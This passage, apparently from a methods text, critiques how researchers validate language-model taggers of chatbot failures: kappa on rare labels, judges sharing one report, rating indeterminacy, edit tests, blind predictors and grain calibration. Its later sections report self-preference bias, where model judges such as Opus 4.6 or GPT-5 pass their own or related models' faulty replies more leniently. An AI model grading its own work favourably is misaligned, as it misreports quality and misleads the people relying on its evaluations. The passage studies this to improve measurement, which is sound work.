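Once a team has fixed its codebook, the easiest check on a tagger is to have another annotator label the same conversations and count how often the labels match. Researchers often do no other check. Desai and colleagues found a comparison with reference labels, usually human ones, in 39 of the 50 measurement tasks they reviewed, and no reported check of any kind in eight. Some of the comparisons were very small, including one in which people had labelled 50 of 68,000 posts, too few to test a tag for anything rare.

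### Kappa and rare failures

Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 conversations and each flags 50 of them as failures. Both flag 20 of the same conversations, each flags 30 that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 920. They agree on 940 conversations, or 94%, but on only 20 of the 80 that at least one of them flagged.

The 94% is so high mainly because the failure is rare. If each annotator had picked 50 conversations at random, both would have flagged about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them, and neither would have flagged 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Chance alone would therefore produce 90.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the annotators covered:

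κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each flagged 500 of 1,000 conversations and disagreed on 60, percent agreement would be 94%, chance agreement 50% and kappa 0.88. If they each flagged far fewer and still disagreed on 60, percent agreement would still be 94%, but chance agreement would be higher and kappa lower. This is why Desai and colleagues warn that percent agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are.

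Kappa falls as a failure becomes rarer, even if the annotators are just as good. Suppose two annotators each catch 80% of true failures, wrongly flag 5% of everything else, and make their mistakes independently. If half of all conversations contain the failure, they agree on 79% of conversations and their kappa is 0.58. If only 2% contain it, they agree on 90% and their kappa is 0.18. A low kappa on a rare tag therefore doesn't prove that the annotators were careless or the codebook was vague. It is still a good reason not to trust single flags, because at 2% the second annotator confirms fewer than a quarter of the first one's flags.

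A scheme with several tags has a kappa for each, and researchers summarize agreement across the tags in two ways. Macro kappa is the plain mean of the tags' kappas, so a rare tag counts as much as a common one. Micro kappa pools all the decisions into one calculation, so disagreements about rare tags have little effect. When Potts and Sudhof compared Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 10,000 WildChat transcripts, the archetypes had a micro kappa of 0.81 and a macro kappa of 0.60. Kappa was 0.92 for the confidence trap and 0.81 for the walkaway, but only 0.43 for the partial recovery and 0.32 for the drift.

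The models agreed about the drift in 94% of transcripts, the same percentage as in the invented example. If they used the tag about equally often, the published figures imply that each put it on about 460 of the 10,000 transcripts and that they had only about 160 of these in common. Anyone who wants to study drifting conversations should look at that row and ignore the 0.81. (The macro figure is a little too harsh. It includes a stray ninth label, "the visible", which isn't an archetype and has a kappa of zero. The mean without it is 0.67.)

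### Two models reading one report

Potts and Sudhof tried three versions of their procedure. The two models read only the signal report in the first, only the transcript in the second, and both in the third. The kappas here are micro kappas.

| What the models read | Failure tags: kappa | Failure tags: agreement | Archetypes: kappa | Archetypes: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal report only | 0.84 | 94% | 0.81 | 94% |
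| Transcript only | 0.62 | 86% | 0.52 | 84% |
| Both | 0.77 | 91% | 0.68 | 90% |

They chose the signal report and write that with it the model annotators "disagree on only 6% of cases". A case here is a yes-or-no decision about one category, and each transcript has several. For the failure tags, each transcript gets one of four values: no failure, visible, invisible or mixed. If one model answers "invisible" and the other "no failure", they disagree about those two values but agree that the transcript is neither visible nor mixed, so the calculation scores them as half in agreement. The disagreement rates for the four values add up to 24%, and each transcript the models differ on is counted twice, so they gave different answers for about 12% of transcripts. When they read only the transcripts, they differed on about 28%. For the archetypes, they averaged about one disagreement for every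 two transcripts even with the signal report.

A bigger difficulty is that both models read the same report, so their agreement may reflect the report rather than the conversation. The signals in the report are much less reliable than the tags based on it, with a kappa of 0.49 for "factual error" and 0.46 for "false confidence". When the models read the transcripts directly, their kappa for the confidence trap is 0.51, about what one would expect if they often disagree on whether an answer was wrong. With the signal report, it rises to 0.92. The models that wrote the report still disagreed about the facts, but both annotators start from the same account of that disagreement, so they can agree on a tag even when the report is wrong.

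The report may well make the tags more accurate, because it combines the readings of three models and notes where they differ, and a panel often does better than one reader. But agreement between two annotators who share the report can't show that it does. In a fairer test, two separate groups of models would each write a report, and each annotator would get a different one.

Adding the transcript to the report lowered agreement, so details in the conversation must have led to labels that departed from the report. Some of those departures may have been corrections, and a team that picks the procedure with the highest agreement loses any corrections along with the noise. The transcript raised agreement for one archetype, the contradiction unravel, from a kappa of 0.54 to 0.65. This makes sense because an annotator has to see two statements to judge whether they conflict.

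Agreement was more worrying for the walkaway, the most common archetype. On raw transcripts, the two models agreed about it only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16. These figures are possible only if one model tagged most transcripts as walkaways and the other tagged a minority, with a gap of more than 40 percentage points between their rates. Nearly all the transcripts tagged by the model that used the tag less often must also have been tagged by the other. The models therefore seem to have applied similar criteria with very different thresholds. With the signal report, kappa rose to 0.81.

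Potts and Sudhof defend their choice by saying that high agreement matters most to them because they study broad patterns, not individual transcripts. This would be a good defence if the disagreements were scattered errors that roughly cancelled out. But the share of conversations that end in a walkaway is itself a broad pattern, and two leading models differed greatly on it when they read the conversations for themselves. Their estimates converged when they used the shared report, but this didn't show which model had been closer to the truth. If the report is biased in one direction, the totals will be too, however well the two models agree.

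They also argue that the tagger is far more capable than the chatbots in WildChat and can therefore detect their failures reliably. This is plausible for the factual mistakes of a 2023 chatbot, although the comparison includes no human labels to confirm it. The argument is less convincing for their test of newer models, in which the failure rate on 2,000 single-message prompts fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the new ones. Much of that fall is probably real, but some of the new replies came from Opus 4.6, which was also the tagger, and a model that gets a fact wrong in an answer is likely to miss the same error when tagging.

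### Checking a tagger against people

Sharma and colleagues compared their tagger's ratings with those of one human labeller. They used English-language conversations on which users had left feedback, and deliberately included many that an early version of the tagger had rated severe. The labeller rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these exactly and was within one level on 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched slightly more exactly, 76%, but was within one level on only 90%, so they chose Opus.

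The agreement figure in the main text counts ratings within one level of each other, which the paper describes as "high agreement". This is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. Suppose people rate 70% of conversations as none, 20% as mild, 7% as moderate and 3% as severe. A tagger that always answers "mild" is within one level for all but the severe cases, so it scores 97%. Its exact-match rate is 20% and its kappa is zero.

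Answering "mild" every time would have worked less well on the set that Sharma and colleagues used, because they had added severe cases. If the four levels had been equally common, that answer would have been within one level 75% of the time. So Opus's 96% does show that it seldom confuses the two ends of a scale. It was off by two or more levels in only 13 of the 350 ratings, compared with 34 for Sonnet.

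The study's main results are rates of "severe" potential and of "moderate or severe" potential, which depend on finer distinctions than that. A tagger that is one level off can move a conversation across either threshold and still count as correct. The exact-match figure is more relevant to these results, and it means that about one rating in four differed from the labeller's. Exact match also varied between scales, and action distortion potential was one of the harder ones. With 50 ratings per scale, an observed match of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 85%.

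It is hard to say whether 74% is good, because nobody measured how often a second person would have agreed with the first. The tagger is about as good as a person if two careful people agree 75% of the time, but much worse if they agree 95% of the time. The team set the boundaries between the levels by having Sonnet 4.5 invent examples and ask a researcher to rate them until the line seemed clear. The labeller may have thought about these questions in much the same way as that researcher, so someone from outside the team would have been a harder test.

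Sharma and colleagues checked the screening step on a larger sample, but without human labels. They ran both the Haiku screener and the full Opus tagger on 5,000 conversations with user feedback. The screener kept 88% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. They report this as "almost 90%" of relevant conversations, but Opus determined which ones were relevant, so a case that both models missed doesn't count against the screener. These conversations also differed in kind from those in the main study. The screener discarded 78% of them, compared with 93% of the main study's 1.5 million, and the share of relevant conversations it kept may have differed too.

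The check was smaller still for signs that the harm had actually occurred, such as regret over a message. The team adjusted the prompts until the output matched their own judgement on "a handful of positive examples". They argue that a tagger prone to false alarms would have produced many false hits in the larger dataset from which these examples came. That is reasonable evidence that the tagger isn't very loose, but a handful of examples is too few to show whether 90% or 60% of its hits are right.

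Comparison with human labels did not reveal one serious error in the authority projection tag. The tag is meant for users who treat the AI as their superior, and it was among the scales with the most exact matches to those labels. Sharma and colleagues found the error when they grouped the tagged conversations and read summaries of the groups. In many of the conversations the hierarchy was reversed, and users had made the AI call them "Master" or describe itself as a servant. This was the second most common kind among the 539 conversations they sorted by role, after those in which users treated the AI as an expert or mentor.

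Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this as a flaw in the classifier, and add that such chats might do harm in another way, by inflating the user's sense of authority. The tagger was presumably triggered by the language of masters and servants, regardless of which role the user had. A comparison on 50 conversations could easily miss this error because it may have contained no such case. Reading the tagged conversations, or even summaries of them, adds little work to an agreement study and can reveal errors that a single agreement score does not show.

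### What the categories do to the score

Agreement also depends on how fine the annotators' categories are. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) used an automated judge to decide whether models had given unsafe answers to risky prompts. One of them scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels. When the labels were only failure and no failure, the researcher and the judge agreed on 80% of answers, with a kappa of 0.60. They agreed less on the original benchmark's three-level scale, mainly because the judge's "non-refusal" category didn't correspond to the human's middle category. The researchers therefore used only the two-way split, which is sensible as long as nobody later draws conclusions from the three levels.

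Their agreement figures also depend heavily on the sample. The reported precision and recall imply that the human marked about 96 of the 200 answers as failures and that the judge wrongly flagged about 17 of the other 104, or 16%. In the study itself, the judge flagged only 7.5% of one model's answers and 0.6% of the other's. It can't have wrongly flagged 16% of ordinary safe answers, so the validation sample must have contained many more borderline ones. A kappa from such a sample describes the judge's performance on that mixture and may be quite different on other samples.

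Merging categories can also hide disagreement that matters. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots make the right kind of conversational move, such as repeating a sentence when asked or letting a conversation end. A judge model labels the move, and fixed rules then turn the label into a pass or a fail. The judge and a single human annotator reached a kappa of 0.90 on passes and fails. That figure doesn't reflect disagreement over whether a reply to a user's "got it" is an acknowledgement or an assessment, because the rules accept both. But the paper also reports that 71% of models' failures to repeat themselves are paraphrases. That finding depends on the finer labels, and the pass/fail kappa doesn't measure agreement on those.

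Still, 0.90 is high, probably largely because the categories describe things visible in the text, such as whether a reply repeats the previous sentence. Most of the agent-team failures in MAST are also visible in the text. Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88 between their human experts and 0.77 between the experts and a model that applied the same codebook. The model therefore came fairly close to the experts but agreed with them less than they agreed with each other.

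### Agreeing on the same mistake

A human check with a large sample and a good kappa can still go wrong if people and models share a misconception. In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pita (2026) argues that agreement with human annotators establishes a model's reliability as a coder but not its construct validity. One of the paper's examples is a study in which Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT and human raters to judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. The researchers also knew whether each pair had exchanged contact details, a criterion that didn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript.

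ChatGPT's ratings and the humans' ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but with the outcome at only about 0.12. The raters agreed because they relied on the same popular assumption about flirting. According to Pita, they all treated negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it was weakly associated with attraction.

A single study is limited evidence, and Pita points out that its raters were predicting an outcome rather than applying a codebook. Exchanging contact details is also an imperfect sign of attraction, since some people do it to be polite and others are too shy, so even accurate ratings might have correlated with it only modestly. Still, failure taggers could easily agree with each other without being accurate. If two taggers both read a missing goodbye as a sign that the user gave up, they would agree about nearly every log with only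 one question, whatever the users thought of the answers.

A low kappa on a common category is good evidence against a tagger, while a high kappa only removes one reason to doubt it. If a conversation has one correct label and two annotators give different ones, at least one is wrong. The annotators in the invented example disagreed on 60 conversations, so they made at least 60 mistakes between them, which is a lot when each flagged only 50. Similarly, the models that tagged WildChat gave different failure tags to about 12% of transcripts when they had the signal report, so their average error rate was at least 6%. When they had only the transcripts, it was at least 14%. The true rates could be far higher, because conversations that both models mislabeled in the same way aren't counted in these minimums.

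### When competent readers differ

Some conversations don't have one correct label, although all of this assumes they do. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a short speech for his father's seventieth birthday, gets a funny one and writes nothing more. One annotator tags a silent mismatch because a son would want something warm on such an occasion. Another sees no failure, because the man didn't specify a tone and the speech is good. Both have read the log carefully and know the codebook. Neither has made a mistake, and more training wouldn't make them agree.

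In the shoe buyer's case, by contrast, there is a correct answer to whether "misinformed user" applies. The log doesn't contain it, but a phone call to the buyer would settle it. In the speech case, a phone call might reveal what the son had wanted, but the team would still have to decide whether a good answer to a vague request counts as a failure. In both cases, a form that offers only "yes" and "no" makes annotators guess, and their guesses then look like opinions about the conversation.

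Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when raters consider more than one label reasonable but have to choose one. Evaluators usually combine several raters' choices into one "gold" label and score the model against it. But raters and models may choose differently among the reasonable labels, and the score then partly measures whether the model has the same habits as the raters.

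Scoring taggers against a single gold label can lead a team to choose the worse one when some conversations have more than one reasonable label. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 conversations are open to more than one label and 800 are clear. Tagger A mislabels 2% of the clear ones and chooses the opposite label from the human raters on the open ones. Tagger B mislabels 10% of the clear ones but happens to choose the same labels as the raters on the open ones. Against the gold labels, A scores 78% and B scores 92%. If the team accepts any label that the raters consider reasonable, A scores 98% and B still scores 92%.

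Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every label they could defend. The team can then see which conversations have more than one defensible label and judge the tagger mainly on the others. It can also report a range instead of a single rate, for example that 8% of conversations are failures on any reasonable reading and another 7% on some readings. This takes more of the raters' time, and a lazy rater can mark everything as defensible. If the raters mark more than one label for half the conversations, the codebook probably needs revision.

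Some disagreements that look legitimate are ordinary errors, so it helps to have annotators explain their labels to each other. If one annotator missed that the cited paragraph of the law doesn't exist, she will usually change her label once someone points it out. If both keep their labels after the discussion, the conversation is a good candidate for the open group, or the rule needs another sentence. Adding a sentence narrows the definition, so the team should decide which reading it wants before checking how each would affect the kappa.

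Comparisons between two language models will tend to miss conversations that have more than one defensible label. The models learned from much the same text, so they may choose the same label where people would split evenly. Some of the WildChat transcripts on which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed are probably of this kind. To estimate how many, a team could ask several people to mark every label they could defend for a few hundred of these transcripts.

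## Controlled tests of whether the tagger applies the definition

A controlled test, unlike an agreement study, deliberately changes one thing, such as a fact in the conversation, the wording of the prompt or the model that does the tagging. The labels should change if the definition requires it and otherwise stay the same.

### Right labels by the wrong route

Controlled tests are useful mainly because, as Pita points out, a language model can choose the correct label from a surface feature that tends to accompany the construct, and its agreement with human coders won't reveal this. For example, Sharma and colleagues' authority projection tag seems to have responded to talk of masters and servants regardless of which role the user had.

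Whether a tagger applies the definition or relies on a surface feature matters when a team uses it on new topics, users or models, because the feature may no longer accompany the construct there. If the team only wants a single figure for a fixed set of logs, it can check a random sample of the labels against an independent standard to estimate how often they are right in that set.

Suppose a tagger for the confidence trap (a wrong answer, stated without hedging, that the user doesn't challenge) actually tags every answer that cites a specific source. In 1,000 logs from a 2023 chatbot, 100 answers cite a particular statute or paper, and 90 of these are wrong because the chatbot made up the source. A hand check would find 90% of the tags correct. The company then gives the chatbot a search tool, after which 300 of 1,000 answers cite a source and only 15 of those are wrong. The tag rate has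 tripled from 10% to 30%, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that the search tool had made the chatbot much worse, even though far fewer of the tagged answers are wrong.

Errors can also differ between groups within one set of texts. Pita describes a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes developed by trained sociologists. On ten of the codes, the best model's errors varied with who was speaking. For low educational ambition, the errors differed so much between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and parents of daughters, that they could reverse the direction of a finding. A conventional classifier trained on the sociologists' codes had this problem on only one code. The study shows how errors that vary with the speaker can create a difference between groups in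 the results, though it isn't a case of correct codes reached for the wrong reasons, since the language models were often wrong.

McCoy and colleagues, also cited by Pita, provide a better example of models relying on the wrong cue. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on pairs that shared most of their words although the second sentence didn't follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs fell below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for experts, because the models had learned to treat shared words as a sign that the second sentence followed. These models were far weaker than today's taggers, so the study shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is now.

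### When rewording the prompt reverses the error

Pita's most striking evidence concerns moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few kinds, including care and authority. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each foundation, it found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as authority. In another study, GPT-4 saw all the foundations at once and chose the ones that applied. It used authority far too often, and human coders agreed with only 13% to 19% of its authority labels.

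These were different studies, so the comments and human coders may have differed as well as the prompts. Abdurahman and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they kept the texts the same. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model marked authority 96% more often than people did. With examples, it marked authority 38% less often than people did. For every 100 human labels, the model's count fell from 196 to 62. A team that added examples to its codebook between two annual reports could therefore report that a failure had fallen by two thirds even if the conversations had not changed.

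Pita concludes that a tagger whose errors reverse when the prompt wording changes is not measuring the construct. He doubts that difficulty alone explains the reversal, because the care labels stayed stable under the same prompt changes. But people also find authority harder to label than care. The best human annotator reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.67 on authority and 0.87 on care. The wording could also have changed how much evidence the model requires before it applies the authority label. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same comments rank as the strongest cases under every prompt. However, the best language model's F1 on authority was only 0.25, which suggests that its threshold wasn't the only problem.

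Worked examples may also teach a model less than they appear to. When Min and colleagues replaced the labels on their prompt examples with random ones, performance fell by at most 5% across twelve model configurations. Pita infers that examples mostly cue associations the model already has. That inference is compatible with the authority result, because examples could change how readily a model uses a label without teaching it the definition.

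### Edits that should change the tag, and edits that shouldn't

An edit test checks more directly whether a tagger applies its definition. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two requirements. The verdict should change when an edit changes what the construct depends on, and *construct sensitivity* is the share of such edits that change it. The verdict should stay the same when an edit changes only the surface, and *invariance* is the share of those edits that leave it unchanged. Both measures are needed because a tagger that always answers "no" has perfect invariance, and one that changes its answer after every edit has perfect construct sensitivity.

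Chen and colleagues' construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the scope of a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim stronger without widening it, for example by deleting "may". The surface edits changed things like formatting, register and word order. One model generated the edits, a model from a different family checked them, and three people then labelled all 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if most annotators agreed with its intended effect, and dropped any type of edit with average agreement below 75%. That left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that shouldn't.

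Seven models from seven vendors then scored the sentences. Chen and colleagues chose the cutoff for a change of verdict so that each model kept its verdict after at least 90% of the surface edits. On average, the models kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the surface edits and changed them after 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of correct changes, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 9%. All seven detected wider scope more often than greater strength, with averages of 38% and 26%. They detected the removal of a hedge least often, at 21%.

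The low average has several possible causes besides blindness to the construct. A model that uses only a few points of the scale can't register small changes, and one of the seven gave Chen and colleagues only two usable cutoffs. The human annotators saw each pair side by side, while the models seem to have scored the sentences separately, which makes a missing "may" harder to notice. Most of the models were also small, cheap ones. Even so, the average would have to be wrong by a lot before "stable" could mean "valid". (The abstract also claims that scope and strength respond in opposite ways to an instruction to be accurate, but the experiments section says that this was "Not measured here".)

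A team could use the shoe conversation to build the same test for the confidence trap. Changing "30 days" to "14 days" and replacing the invented paragraph number with the real one should remove the tag. Adding "but I'm not sure, please check with the shop" should also remove it. The tag should stay if the woman is buying a coat instead of shoes or if the chatbot answers in bullet points. In Potts and Sudhof's procedure, correcting the return period would also test whether the models that mark the signals can tell which period is legally correct.

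Chen and colleagues had trouble making surface edits that preserved meaning. Their generator padded sentences with phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which add claims, and in the first batch most annotators judged that 67% of the padded sentences had changed in meaning. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%. The annotators still disagreed about edits that added detail, because the codebook had no rule on whether extra precision changes a claim. The definition of the confidence trap has a similar gap. If a team deletes "Great, thanks!" from the shoe conversation, the user still hasn't challenged the answer, but there is less evidence that she accepted it. The team has to settle this case in the codebook before it can tell whether the tagger has passed.

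Even perfect edits can only show that a tagger responds to an error, a hedge or an objection in the text, not that it responds to the user's belief.

### A predictor without the relevant information

Another control removes the information the construct depends on instead of changing it. If a predictor without that information reproduces the labels nearly as well as the tagger does, the tagger's agreement with those labels is poor evidence that it applies the definition.

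Chen and colleagues tried to predict which reply was labelled better in public collections of paired replies, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Their predictors matched 62% of the labels in RewardBench, 55% in RM-Bench and 67% in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. Guessing would match about 50%. RewardBench's designers had tried to remove the advantage of long replies by keeping the preferred ones short, so choosing the shorter reply is right for about 60% of its pairs. The predictors did worst on RM-Bench, probably because its designers deliberately varied the style of every reply.

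A label that a blind predictor can guess may still be correct. For example, people may prefer longer answers partly because longer answers contain more of what they need. The predictors also did much worse when Chen and colleagues trained them on one collection and tested them on another, so they had mostly learned patterns specific to particular collections. But a judge that matches 70% of the MT-Bench votes does little better than a blind predictor, which does not assess the quality of the answers.

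A suitable blind predictor for the confidence trap would see the user's messages but not the chatbot's. It should do somewhat better than chance because some questions are harder than others. If it did as well as the full tagger, the tags would hardly depend on whether the answers were wrong. The invisible tag doesn't need a program for this test, because someone who called every failure in the WildChat sample invisible, without reading any of them, would match Opus 4.6 on 79% of them.

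Giving the tagger extra information should also improve its accuracy, and Pita treats it as a warning sign when it doesn't. Hou and colleagues used a model to code students' notes on a text, partly for whether each note made an original argument. The model was less accurate when they also gave it the text, even though judging originality requires the text. Pita takes this as evidence that the model was relying on words such as "think" and "believe", but models also sometimes do worse simply because the input is longer.

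### Splitting the definition into questions

Pita's own proposal, *grain calibration*, is to build the tagger so that researchers can see how it reaches each code. The researcher splits the construct into the components that its theory requires, then turns each component into yes-or-no questions simple enough for a model to answer from the text. The model quotes the words that support each answer. A stated rule, usually a logistic regression fitted to human codes, combines the answers into the final code. The researcher then compares the weights in the rule with the theory. If an essential question has a weight near zero, or one question alone determines the code, she rewrites the questions and fits the rule again.

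Applied to the confidence trap and the shoe conversation, the questions might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI make a checkable claim? | Yes | "30 days from delivery" |
| Is the claim false? | Yes | The statute, which gives 14 days |
| Does the AI hedge? | No | Nothing to quote |
| Does the user challenge the claim? | No | "Great, thanks!" |
| Does the user believe the claim? | Unknown | Nothing in the log settles it |

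Under the combining rule, the tagger would tag a conversation only if the claim is false, the AI doesn't hedge and the user doesn't object. If the fitted weight on falsity is close to zero, the tagger is detecting a confident tone.

The table also shows where the method fits badly. The most important evidence is outside the conversation, so a quotation can show which claim the model checked but not that the claim is false. When a hedge is absent, there are no words to quote. Probably the most useful result, which requires no statistics, is that the question about belief has no answer, so the team must either drop the question and rename the tag or find evidence elsewhere.

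Potts and Sudhof already split their task into signals, but Opus 4.6 now combines them internally, so nobody can inspect the rule. Their first version was closer to Pita's proposal because it defined the archetypes as combinations of signals. However, some of those signals overlapped. The definition of "false confidence" covered incorrect information, so a single mistake could trigger both that signal and "factual error".

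By Pita's own criteria, the method doesn't suit archetypes derived from reading logs, because no prior theory specifies which components they must have. It would suit the disempowerment scales better. He presents no data of his own and leaves the demonstration to a forthcoming paper. The nearest thing to supporting evidence is in the speed-dating study, where splitting the coding task after the fact roughly doubled the variance that the model's predictions explained. If the starting point was the correlation of about 0.12 with the real outcome, the explained variance rose from about 1.5% to 3%.

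Splitting a task can also introduce errors. GPT-4 missed most of the authority comments when it had a separate question for each foundation. Because the rule is fitted to human codes, a mistake that all the coders share can also end up in the weights. Pita hopes the theory will expose such mistakes, but accepts that this works only if there are independent grounds for trusting the components.

### Two versions of the same study

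A cruder test is to change the whole instrument while keeping the material similar. Potts and Sudhof in effect ran such a test when they revised their paper. Both versions use WildChat.

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 196,704 | 100,000 |
| Tagger | One Claude Sonnet model | Three models mark signals, and Opus 4.6 tags from their report |
| Signals | 28 | 63 |
| Measure of trouble | Quality below "good" | Contains a failure |
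| Share in trouble | 37% | 63% |
| Share of failures that are invisible | 78% | 79% |
| The same share in longer conversations | 55% | 50% |
| Most common archetype | The drift | The walkaway |

The two rates of trouble, 37% and 63%, don't show a rise, because the chatbots' answers were from the same period and the figures count different things. "Below good" includes conversations rated "acceptable", which technically succeeded but had hidden problems. It sounds broader than "failed", yet it covered far fewer conversations. The sample, the signals, the tagger and the question all changed, so we can't tell how much of the gap each one caused. Neither version compares its rate with an independent standard, so we also can't tell which rate is more accurate.

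The nearly identical invisible shares are less reassuring than they look, because conversation length explains most of the match. All failures in the 63% of conversations with one user message count as invisible, and about half of the failures in longer conversations do. If failures were equally common in short and long conversations, the invisible share would be 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.50, or about 82%. Replacing the 0.50 with the first version's figure for longer conversations gives 83%. A tagger that picked failures at random would therefore also produce an invisible share near 80%, as long as it could detect when a user had complained.

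The archetypes, which depend more on the tagger's judgement, were much less stable. The drift was the most common archetype in the first version, but in the current version the annotators applied it to only about 5% of transcripts. The "mystery failure" catch-all accounted for 117 of about 1,000 cases in a follow-up sample from the first version and now appears in 10 of 100,000 transcripts.

Potts and Sudhof tried other taggers on the first version's scheme. Opus 4.6 gave a similar distribution of archetypes to the Sonnet model, while GPT-5.2 produced many more mystery failures. GPT-5.2 found fewer signals, and from this they concluded that it was worse at the task. It may have missed real signals, or it may have raised fewer false alarms. The agreement between the two Claude models doesn't show which explanation is right.

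### Newer models, tagged by one of them

Potts and Sudhof tested newer models by applying the same tagger to new replies to 2,000 prompts, a test they call Future-2K. Two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1) wrote the replies, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The vast majority of the remaining failures are tagged invisible, as expected, because no user saw the new replies.

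The starting figure of 41.7% is well below the main study's rate. That study's numbers imply that about 36,000 of its 63,000 single-message conversations, or 57%, contained a failure. A random sample of 2,000 would almost never come out as low as 41.7%, so either the prompts or the tagging must have differed from the main study.

The result also contradicts an earlier judgement by the same model. For the first version, Opus 4.6 had reviewed about 1,000 failures and judged that 94% would probably persist with a much more capable model, including at least 89% in every archetype. If that were right, the failure rate on the 2,000 prompts should have stayed at about 39%. The earlier sample included longer conversations, where failures may be harder to fix, and Potts and Sudhof had warned that the prediction needed testing on newer models. But a gap this large means that Opus 4.6 either badly underestimated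 newer models when it made the prediction or missed many of their failures when it tagged the conversations.

It might miss them because of *self-preference*, a model's tendency to judge its own output too favourably. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this in a setup close to failure tagging, where a judge answers yes or no for each criterion. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They measured the rate at which the judge wrongly passed replies that had failed a criterion, then divided the rate for the judge's own replies by the rate for replies from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

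On code, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. On instruction-following, it was 0.98 for Sonnet, and only two of the 12 judges were clearly above 1. Pombal and colleagues also found that judges favored models from their own family. On a medical benchmark with subjective criteria, the bias was worse for criteria that describe a fault, as most failure signals do. A vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

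Potts and Sudhof's procedure gives some protection because Opus 4.6 assigns the final tags without seeing the reply, so it can't recognise its own writing at that stage. But the signals come from Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all of which also wrote replies. When Opus wrote the reply, the three models that checked it included Opus itself and Sonnet, a close relative. GPT-4.1 wrote replies but did no tagging, so its failure rate should be the least affected, although GPT-5.4 is from the same family.

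Some apparent self-preference may arise because the judge can't tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge's own wrong answers are mostly on questions it finds hard, where it would also struggle to judge anyone else's answer. They had judges compare pairs of answers. Whenever a judge's own answer was the worse of the two, they replaced it with another model's equally bad answer to the same question and measured whether the judge still favoured it. On average, preference for these substituted answers accounted for about 90% of the self-preference they had measured, and half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance. The remaining preference may matter more for strong taggers, since on one set of open-ended questions it was about zero for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 12 percentage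 points for the largest one tested. *Play Favorites* (2025) adds that a judge may rate its own answers higher because they are better, so researchers need an independent measure of quality before they call this bias.

For Future-2K, gaps in the tagger's knowledge are a bigger threat than self-preference. Suppose the tagger normally misses 20% of failures, never raises a false alarm, and reports failures in 8% of the new replies. The true rate is then 10%. If self-preference made misses 1.78 times as common, as it did for Sonnet 4.5 on code, the tagger would miss about 36% of failures and the true rate would be 12.5%. That could change which of the new models looks best, but it would barely affect the fall from 41.7%. If the new models fail mainly where the tagger also lacks the relevant knowledge, it might miss 80% of their failures, and the true rate would be 40%. That case is extreme, and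 newer models surely make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, but the tags alone can't rule it out.

A tagger that relied on the wrong surface features would cause the same problem. For example, if it had learned to recognise failures by the clumsy style of older chatbots, it would miss similar errors in the smoother writing of newer ones.

Planting errors would test whether the tagger misses more errors in new replies than in old ones. A team could take 200 old and 200 new replies that experts have found correct, change one important fact in each, and run the tagger on them. If it catches 80% of the planted errors in the old replies and 50% in the new ones, part of the reported improvement comes from the tagger. Some of the planted errors should involve facts that the tagger gets wrong when asked directly, because it is most likely to share those errors with the models it is checking.

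## How errors on single conversations affect measured failure rates

A tagger that fails some of these tests may still seem good enough for measuring how often chatbots mislead people, because that requires the right total, not the right label for the shoe buyer. Potts and Sudhof say that they are looking for broad patterns. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, show where the usual defence, that errors average out, fails. They describe the defence as follows: if a model's mistakes are random, a large enough sample should still lead to correct conclusions.

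In a failure rate, though, mistakes cancel only if the tagger misses exactly as many failures as it invents, and nothing pushes it towards that balance. If it wrongly tags 5% of good conversations, it does so in a sample of a thousand and in a sample of a million. The larger sample only gives a more precise version of the wrong number. If p is the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the tagger reports a rate of

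q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term is the failures it catches, and the second is its false alarms.

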